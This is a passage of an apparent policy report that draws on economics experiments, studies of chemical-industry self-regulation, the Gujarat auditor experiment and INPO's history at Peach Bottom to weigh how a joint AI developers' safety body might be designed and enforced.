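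If all 12 players chose penalties and paid in their full first allowance of 20 tokens, each would earn 52 tokens in the round, including the second allowance. A player who kept the first allowance while the other 11 paid theirs in would earn about 69. Six of the others could cancel that gain by each spending one token to penalize the player.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reports the results of an earlier experiment alongside those of their own repetition of it, with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In the original experiment, 37 per cent of participants chose the system with penalties in the first round, and they earned less than the others, 39 tokens against 44. By the last round, 93 per cent were in the system with penalties. They contributed an average of 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while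 the few who stayed out earned 42. The original abstract, which Giberson (2006) quoted on an economics blog, describes the system with penalties as "the undisputed winner".

The replication mostly confirmed this. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had registered in advance. In Oxford only 64 per cent chose penalties in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. In Valencia 92 per cent chose penalties but contributed only about 11 of their 20 tokens, so agreeing to a strict system didn't always lead to full cooperation. The experimenters kept the original prices for punishing and rewarding, so these data don't show how expensive punishment could become before people stopped using it.

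In all seven laboratories, people who chose penalties earned less in the first round than people who avoided them. If a new joint body also brings early losses, a developer that judges it by its first year might leave before the benefits arrive.

Rivals who can punish each other can also abuse that power. In games like these, some players punish people who contributed generously, which economists call antisocial punishment. The economist Ernst Fehr later found that it almost disappeared when judges decided the penalties. A developer might file a complaint to delay a competitor's launch, which is a reason to leave the decision to staff who don't work for any member.

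### When one player stays out

Players who avoided the penalties in the *Science* experiment also gave up their share of that pool. An AI developer has more reason to stay out of a joint safety body, because it would still benefit if members' testing prevented an accident.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, built this temptation into the game. Four players each receive 20 points per round, which they can keep or put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. Players first say whether they would join an organisation whose members must put all their points into the pool. Those who say yes learn how many others did, then vote on whether to go ahead. The organisation forms only if all of them agree, and its members share a cost of 2 points. Outsiders still choose how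 much to contribute and get the same return from the pool as members.

The rules give the following earnings per round, in points, if outsiders pay in nothing:

| Members | Each member (0.4) | Each outsider (0.4) | Each member (0.65) | Each outsider (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

In the 0.4 version, three members earn 23.3 points each, more than the 20 they would get without an organisation. Two members would lose points by founding one. If players care only about their own points, the most stable outcome is an organisation of three members, with the fourth player free riding, because it would collapse if any of the three left. In the 0.65 version, two members are enough to make an organisation worthwhile.

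People didn't behave that way. Kosfeld and colleagues had 11 fixed groups of four play each version for 20 rounds in Amsterdam. When exactly three players in the 0.4 version offered to join, they founded the organisation only 23 per cent of the time. When all four offered, they founded it 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. In the 0.65 version, the figures over all rounds were 37 per cent with three players and 91 per cent with four. Most of the organisations that players founded included all four of them.

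Kosfeld and colleagues explain the no votes by a sense of fairness. In the 0.4 version, an outsider finishes 20.7 points ahead of each of three members. Suppose a member experiences each point of that lead as a loss of α/3 points, where α measures how much the member minds being behind and 3 is the number of other players. Founding the organisation is then worth:

23.3 − 20.7α/3

This falls below 20 once α exceeds about 0.48, so even a fairly moderate dislike of earning less than others is enough to make a player vote no. In the 0.65 version, a player loses 18.3 points by voting no instead of 3.3, and players did accept three-member organisations more often.

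Members can also vote no to pressure the outsider into joining. In the 0.4 version, a member who votes no gives up 3.3 points now but earns 8.2 more in every later round if the vote brings the fourth player in. The outsider earns 44 points by staying out if the other three go ahead, but only 20 if they don't. Joining brings 31.5, so an outsider who expects the others to vote no has good reason to join. Because the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, it is hard to tell whether members voted no out of resentment or to apply pressure.

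The unanimity rule also made opposition look more widespread than it was. If each of three players votes yes with probability 0.61, independently of the others, all three do so only 23 per cent of the time, but a majority does so about two-thirds of the time. A safety body could let a majority of its prospective members decide whether to form it, but it would then bind companies that had voted against it, and they could leave.

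The option to found an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the 0.4 version. In the 0.65 version they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, but this increase could be due to chance. A failed attempt to found an organisation may even lower contributions. In rounds of the 0.65 version where players had the option and didn't use it, they contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

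Kosfeld and colleagues connect their results with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. After the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he didn't think the protocol would succeed without US participation. If one large AI developer refuses to join a safety body, the others may similarly give up a rule that would have benefited them. They could also use this reluctance by agreeing in advance that the 30-day rule takes effect only when every major developer has signed.

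That tactic works only on a company that prefers a common rule to none. The four players in Amsterdam were equals, but suppose one has 60 points and the others 20 each, with a return of 0.4 as before. If all four join, each earns 47.5. The three small players gain, but the large one would have kept 60 with no organisation, so a no vote would not hurt it. The small players can either form the organisation without it, earning 23.3 points each, or have no organisation. A large developer may gain more than a small one from public trust in AI, and it might want to join if that extra benefit covers its extra costs. The company itself is best placed to judge whether it does, but has a strong incentive to misreport the answer.

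### Auditors whom the plant doesn't choose

In these games, the computer told every player what the others had paid in. A safety body has to rely on inspectors' reports instead, and someone has to pay the inspectors. The best evidence on who should choose and pay them comes from Gujarat, in western India, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor since 1996.

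Each plant picked its auditor and paid the fee, under safeguards that were strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, had to renew its licence every two years, and could lose it for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so auditors were presumably making some of them up.

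In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, so that the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate got 35,000.

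Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but when engineers repeated the readings, they found 59 per cent above it. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, which contained only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

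Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors moving to the new system. A joint body that wants honest testers may do better to change how testers are paid than to look for more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of those plants. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

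The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains why. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was only slightly over the limit, but in over 70 per cent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to one of these measures. In the condition for keeping a rule, better auditors raised p, but this had little effect where F was small.

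Duflo and colleagues can't separate the gains from random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every plant in the new system got all three. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor who was paid more but didn't fear a repeat visit could go on inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The Gujarat results therefore don't support a safety body that sets up a central fund but lets developers pick their own testers.

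The evidence on the bonus is slightly better because it began a year later. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But all of these plants' auditors became eligible at once, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The experiment lasted two years, and they warn that auditors and the engineers checking them might have started colluding if it had run longer.

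### From tokens and chimneys to AI developers

The laboratory groups resemble the AI industry in size, but participants had much less at stake. A participant in Amsterdam earned about €24 and had 20 rounds to learn that cooperation was profitable. A frontier developer has far fewer major releases to learn from. Participants there also couldn't appeal when the organisation deducted their points, whereas a company facing a real penalty can dispute the facts, challenge the body's right to punish it, or resign.

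In the Amsterdam game, an outsider took a free share of what the members produced but didn't lower their earnings by staying out. An AI developer that skips 30 days of testing may also take customers from rivals that do the testing. Members would then have a financial reason to reject a partial coalition, on top of any resentment, and I expect they would reject it more often than the players did.

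The evidence on auditors applies better to AI, because AI testers also want their clients to hire them again. A joint body could collect fees from its members, assign testers by lot and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The first obstacle would be secrecy, since a developer won't readily show an unreleased model to testers who worked for its rival last month. But if it can veto any tester it dislikes, it is again choosing its own auditor. Letting each developer strike only one name from the list before the draw would limit that control.

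Assigning auditors by lottery also requires enough audit firms to choose from. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 during the experiment. Auditors can measure chimney emissions without long experience of the plant. For complex work such as auditing a company's accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for longer than a year. Longer assignments would probably also suit AI testers who need months to learn a developer's systems.

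Repeat tests of AI models would catch less than repeat tests did in Gujarat. Two engineers who sample the same outlet should get similar numbers, so a large gap points to a false report. Putting the same questions to the same AI model again would likewise expose invented results or a switched model, but if the questions were outdated, it would only produce the same reassuring answers. Somebody would also have to check the choice of tests, and experts can disagree about that in good faith.

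The plants in Gujarat had no choice about taking part. They received a letter from a regulator that could shut them down, and the industry went to court to end the audits altogether and lost. Developers in a voluntary body, by contrast, would have to agree to stop choosing their own testers, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

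## Statistical studies: do members behave better, and which bodies survive?

For the first 15 years of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, members graded themselves and didn't have to admit outside auditors. Many chemical companies never joined, but US law makes larger plants report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners are members. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members, which is possible in few other industries.

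### A programme without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The public didn't distinguish between companies, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant. Nash, writing about environmental codes in several American industries, observes that trade associations impose them only where citizens and government think an industry is unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

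The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution and the handling of products by customers. They described practices to adopt without setting targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

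Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did. Competition law also made it wary of penalties, because rivals who punish one another can look like a cartel. One member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Instead of penalties, it relied on meetings where the heads of leading companies could embarrass companies that lagged behind.

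By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that American oil and gas drillers set up a similar programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, note that there was no evidence at the time that Responsible Care or any other such programme had reduced accidents.

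### Which companies joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's releases of 246 chemicals from the government's Toxic Release Inventory and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and classed it as dirty if it released more than predicted and clean if it released less.

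In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme. These members were larger than the other companies, focused more on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known the names were by asking business students which ones they recognised. Such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than other companies of their size and type, and did more of their business in lines that pollute more.

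Adverse selection would produce that pattern, but there are innocent explanations too. A heavily polluting company may join because it has the most to learn from cleaner ones. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would have made the members look worse.

In these years, clean companies didn't leave the programme as dirty ones joined, although theory predicts that they would. King and Lenox found little difference between the companies that joined or left after 1990 and those that stayed. Membership also brought lobbying and other services, so a clean company had reasons to stay even if the programme did nothing for its reputation. An AI safety body could also keep its best members by offering them something else they need, but it would keep its worst members too unless it was willing to expel them.

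In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, for chemical makers, chemical distributors, textile manufacturers and forest-products companies. Heavier polluters were more likely to join where the association did not credibly threaten to expel members. This fits the theory, but four programmes are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways. For example, forest companies and chemical makers have different customers and face different campaigners.

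Few members have much reason to insist on expulsions. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that failed self-regulation often hurts the industry as a whole. A company that demands a rival's removal therefore antagonizes that rival but shares the benefit with the rest of the industry.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox found that companies in the programme improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8.

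A comparison with the years before 1990 gave a similar result. Once Responsible Care existed, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme turned campaigners' and neighbours' attention towards companies outside it.

These results could reflect lasting differences between plants that the data didn't capture, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. The estimated effect was still negative but could have been due to chance. This comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership hadn't helped than that it had done harm. Their models also explained little of the variation in companies' improvement, partly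 because releases tend to stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half. A member that looked only at its own figures would have seen great progress and might well have credited Responsible Care, but the figures for non-members show that it would probably have made that progress anyway. An AI safety body could make the same mistake by reporting only how much more testing its members do than three years ago.

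Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which companies join it. If companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, members will do badly even if the programme helps them. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but has no other influence on the outcome. Suppose local regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it must do part of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If that plant then becomes cleaner, the programme is a plausible reason.

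The study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxic air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted about 20 per cent more than the others. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for the kind of company that joined, so most of the apparent harm came from that difference. For the full sample, plausible effects ranged from a 2 per cent reduction in pollution to a 12 per cent increase. Even a 2 per cent reduction would be small for a programme with 100 practices.

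The 2013 journal version reported a worse result. Using data on 3,278 plants over the same years, it estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, but the large difference between their estimates suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample and the statistical choices.

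The instruments are also open to doubt. One was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Long-standing members may own older plants that are harder to clean up. If so, the instrument would affect pollution directly. Statistical checks found no problem, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. They also had to use the number of employees as a stand-in for output. A plant that replaces workers with machines then looks dirtier per employee even if it releases no more pollution per ton of product. However, they found no benefit when they measured total pollution either.

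### Fewer accidents at the same companies

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a related method to study accidents and reached a much more favourable result. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year) between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate was that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

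The estimate is hard to accept as it stands. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. If the programme prevented as many as the model implies, members would have had about 4.3 without it, nearly four times the rate at non-members. The estimated reduction was even larger, 5.75 per 100 plants, for the 212 accidents that involved process safety or breaches related to the programme's own codes. But these accidents are a subset of the 304, and a programme can't prevent more accidents of one type than it prevents in total.

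Both estimates are also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so they could plausibly be due to chance, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller estimate is easier to believe, although matching can't correct for differences missing from the data.

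The main estimate also relies on an instrument, the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Regulators already required cuts in those pollutants, so the companies that released them gave up less by joining. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that exhaust scrubbers have little to do with preventing explosions or falls. However, a company that handles many hazardous substances may also watch its equipment more closely for other reasons.

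If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the reason, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, is that the two goals have different costs and benefits for companies. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying attention. The annual report that the chief executive had to sign, the meetings with other executives and the safety self-audits may all have made managers pay more attention. Workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution, however, often requires new equipment, and the company may get nothing in return for cutting releases that the law doesn't restrict.

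Protecting a model from theft resembles accident prevention, because the AI developer itself loses if the model is stolen. Giving testers 30 days with a model before launch is more like cutting pollution, because the developer bears the delay while much of the benefit goes to others. A peer group of chief executives may be enough to get companies to protect their models, but it is unlikely to get them to give testers that time.

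### When certification became compulsory

By 2002, the programme required little that the law didn't already, so it was becoming insignificant in Brinks and colleagues' terms. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

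The industry's critics had also become harder to ignore. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's results and the programme's defenders' reply that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal government report which found that his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

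The main change was compulsory certification, which the association introduced in 2005. Accredited outside firms had to audit every member's headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. Before that, the association had offered only voluntary peer review, which didn't check a plant's emissions or compliance with the law.

Vidovic and colleagues tested the new system by comparing changes at member plants before and after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same years. This removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as a recession or a new technology. Emissions fell in both groups, but in the 2013 draft the decline at member plants didn't speed up noticeably after certification began. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic,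 Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, a result that held under several sets of assumptions.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and likewise found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The association also announced its overhaul three years before the audits began, so some members may have changed early, which would make the overhaul's effect look smaller than it was.

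The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass with a modest goal. Bromley and Powell would call this decoupling too, since members could comply fully without polluting any less. The Gujarat experiment got better results with auditors who measured the pollution itself and whom the plants couldn't choose.

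Outside audits of management systems can still sometimes help. The new requirement was modeled on the environmental standard ISO 14001. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords*, a 2005 study of more than 3,000 facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution, found that facilities certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after accounting for past emissions, past violations and the decision to seek a certificate. Toffel reached a similar result in 2006 with a different method. In their review of this research, Vidovic and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions.

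Each facility decides for itself whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, and managers who already plan to reduce emissions have the most reason to apply. Statistical corrections for this are never complete, so part of the favourable result may reflect which facilities wanted a certificate. Under Responsible Care, every member had to get certified or leave the trade association, which brought in companies that cared about the association's lobbying but little about the audit. If self-selection does explain part of the ISO 14001 result, a certificate can be a reliable signal while it is optional and lose some of its value once everyone must have it.

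### Protection from other companies' accidents

A programme that doesn't improve its members' conduct can still be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious accident at some other company in the industry, and a 60 per cent chance that the public then blames everyone, which costs each company $50 million. A company's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × 50, or $3 million a year. Halving the chance of an accident would save it $1.5 million a year, and so would halving the chance of shared blame. Reducing blame with a code of conduct and a good spokesman may cost much less than reducing accidents by rebuilding plants.

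In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King studied how chemical companies' share prices reacted to accidents at other companies between 1980 and 2000. An accident at one company lowered the share prices of others, but they fell less after the industry founded Responsible Care. Investors apparently became less likely to treat an accident at one company as bad news about the rest.

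But other things changed around the same time. The government began publishing each plant's toxic releases in the late 1980s, so investors could tell companies apart without the industry's help. Memories of Bhopal also faded. And if Responsible Care did prevent accidents, investors were right to worry less about its members, who had partly earned the reputation the programme protected.

King and Lenox explain why an association can protect its members without improving their conduct. Fishermen who overfish lose the fish, so an agreement among them has to protect the fish. Chemical companies came together because they were losing public trust, and pollution hurt them only as far as it damaged that trust. Their association could therefore help them by changing public opinion. Common standards may even make this easier by acting as a "smoke screen". Outsiders can learn something from the different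 ways companies respond to criticism on their own, so careless companies are harder to spot once they all follow the same code.

Official praise can continue whatever the evidence shows. King and Lenox published their results in 2000. Two years later, the Duke Chronicle reported, the chemical industry defended Responsible Care by pointing out that the world summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg had just recognised it as a leading initiative.

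AI developers share a reputation too, and a joint body could protect it by publishing standards and answering journalists' questions after an accident. Members would then have a reason to keep paying for the body, which might help it last. But this protection would also weaken the pressure on them to test their models properly. Publishing each developer's testing dates and results would limit the problem, because outsiders could see which developers had tested properly.

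### Surveillance and threats

Whether companies carry out their promises also depends on what regulators do. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of the facilities had committed to finding and reporting their own violations, and Short and Toffel checked whether these facilities' practices and compliance with the law improved.

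Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most need to change, were less likely to keep theirs.

The result on surveillance fits the economic model, in which better detection gives companies more reason to keep a rule. Monitoring competitors should also help, since a company loses less by complying if it expects its rivals to comply. The result on threats fits less well, because facilities that promised under threat did worse, while the model predicts that a threat raises the expected penalty and therefore compliance. Short and Toffel's explanation is that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine a company's own willingness to do the right thing.

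A simpler possibility is that the threat identifies unwilling facilities without making them any less willing. A facility that promises to police itself only when a regulator is about to punish it was probably reluctant from the start. Regulators also don't choose at random whom to watch or threaten, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment.

On both explanations, the timing of a promise matters. An AI developer that joins a safety body in the week before a vote on a strict law deserves closer checking than one that joined when nobody was pressing it. A government that wants the body to work would do more by inspecting developers steadily than by threatening them once and then losing interest. King puts more weight on threats in the Tuck School of Business article, arguing that effective programmes rely on possible government regulation or pressure from nongovernmental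 organisations to discipline members. The two views are compatible if the regulator has real powers but doesn't use a specific threat to extract each promise.

### Alive, dormant or dead

None of these studies shows how long a joint body is likely to last. The best statistics on this come from political scientists who have tracked organisations of states. They have found that an organisation's formal existence is a poor guide to whether it does anything.

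Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) sorted international economic organisations, such as regional trade groups, into three categories. About 52 per cent were alive and working towards their goals, about 10 per cent were essentially dead, and the remaining 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which kept up some activity but made little progress on the tasks their founders had set. Counting the zombies as survivors would give a survival rate of about 90 per cent, although only about half of the organisations were working towards their goals.

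Gray linked an organisation's vitality to whether it could attract talented staff and give them some freedom to make policy. But good staff may be partly a result of vitality, because talented people prefer to work for organisations that are already doing well. Governments also give more freedom to organisations they want to succeed.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations it examined, all founded since 1815, no longer existed. That period included two world wars and the end of several empires, so the figure doesn't give a yearly risk for a body founded now. It also doesn't show how many of the survivors were dormant.

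In their 2021 study, *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order*, Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra examined 150 international organisations from 1815 to 2014 to explain which ones die. They used survival analysis, which estimates how an organisation's features affect its risk of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. Only the size of the secretariat, the permanent staff, had a significant effect on whether an organisation died. Those with more staff coped better with outside pressure. Clauses that made a treaty more flexible had no significant effect, even though governments write them to help an organisation through a crisis.

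A large staff could help an organisation survive. Officials can find it a new task when the old one disappears, which is Huntington's idea of adaptability, and they can lobby governments for money. They also have jobs to defend, so they may keep it going after it has stopped being useful. But the causation could also run the other way, because governments hire people for organisations they intend to keep and let staff shrink at those they have given up on. A joint AI body therefore can't ensure its survival just by hiring 200 people, though one with three employees on loan from its members would have few people with a reason to save it.

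An industry body is more fragile than an international organisation because companies differ from states. States rarely disappear, and a government can easily afford a small yearly contribution almost indefinitely. Closing an international organisation usually requires negotiations between governments, so it is often easier to let its work dwindle, which may explain why Gray found so many zombies. An AI developer can go bankrupt or merge with a rival, its finance department reviews subscriptions every year, and it can usually leave a trade body by sending a letter. International organisations also often have dozens of members, while a body for frontier developers might have five. If one left, the body would lose a fifth of its members and perhaps a much larger share of its income.

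## Case histories: nuclear operators and stockbrokers

Two American industry bodies have outlived their founders and made members do things they didn't want to do. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has sent inspectors to reactors since 1980. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007, has policed stockbrokers since 1939. Both began with little authority. INPO gained more because its members feared each other's accidents, and because it had the backing of a regulator and an insurer. Congress gave the NASD most of its power, in stages.

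### Three Mile Island and the first inspections

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there recognised the problem in time, but the lesson never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined.

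Joseph Rees's history of INPO's early years, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. This shared reputation, of the kind Tirole modelled, gave utilities a reason to found INPO, but each could still hope the others would do the expensive work. INPO therefore had to find out which plants were doing badly and make their owners uncomfortable about it.

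It did so mainly through plant evaluations. Papers that the president of the utility running Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, sent to the government show the procedure (Austin, 1988). INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities watched the plant at work and compared it with written performance objectives. They recorded each shortfall as a numbered finding with a recommendation, and checked whether earlier teams had found the same thing. They presented the results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO then put the plant in one of five categories, with 1 the best, and sent a smaller team back to check on plants in the worse categories.

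INPO kept its plant ratings from the public, but Rees describes annual meetings at which its president showed them all to the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant was at the bottom had to sit among people whose own companies might be harmed by his mistakes. Unlike Responsible Care's self-assessments, these ratings came from outsiders who had spent time in the control room.

INPO's ratings could affect a plant's insurance. The utilities jointly owned an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It asked for INPO's evaluation reports on Peach Bottom as a condition of insurance, and the plant's utility agreed in November 1984. An insurer that sees such reports can charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it.

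The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, had the power to close a reactor, but INPO did not. The two bodies agreed to coordinate their work, and the NRC left much of the oversight of operator training to INPO. The NRC enforced minimum requirements, while INPO pressed plants to go beyond them. Rees thought INPO's peer pressure depended on the NRC's backing, and events at Peach Bottom support his view.

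### Peach Bottom

Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the case in a January 1988 letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric. He and his inspectors had been warning the utility for three years.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that Peach Bottom's performance was declining. Supervisors would not confront or correct their staff, and plant managers believed that head office would overrule them if they took firm action. INPO returned ahead of schedule a year later and put the plant in category 5, the lowest. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that the chief executive, James Everett, received a special letter about it. In March 1986, operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The company hadn't trained them on similar mistakes at other plants. The next month, Pate went to Philadelphia to meet privately with Everett and his chief operating officer.

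The regulator, the NRC, was worried too. In June 1986, it proposed a $200,000 penalty for errors by four licensed operators and complained of a generally complacent attitude. Its chairman met Everett in November. By then, INPO's inspectors had returned, seen some improvement and raised the plant's rating to category 4.

Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. INPO had identified the weak supervision in its evaluations, but six engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. They first told the company's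 managers, and when that failed they went to the NRC.

At Everett's request, INPO assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. The panel met senior management in June and September and objected both times that head office wouldn't accept responsibility. On 28 August, Pate told a special committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office.

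The chief operating officer disputed this on 10 September, saying that outside consultants had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems came from head office and that he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. Three days later, the executives still told the NRC's commissioners that the plant was mainly to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called the response the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from the chairman.

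INPO evaluated the plant again that September and returned it to category 5. When its team presented serious problems at head office in October, Everett asked in effect why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December, Pate asked to see the company's internal interviews about the sleeping. The chief operating officer resisted until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found a seven-inch stack of paper that nobody had analysed. At least one witness described everyone in the control room being asleep at once, and there were accounts of video games and rubber-band fights.

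In a January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He wrote that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear business would not be enough. He provided a copy for every director and asked Everett to give the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

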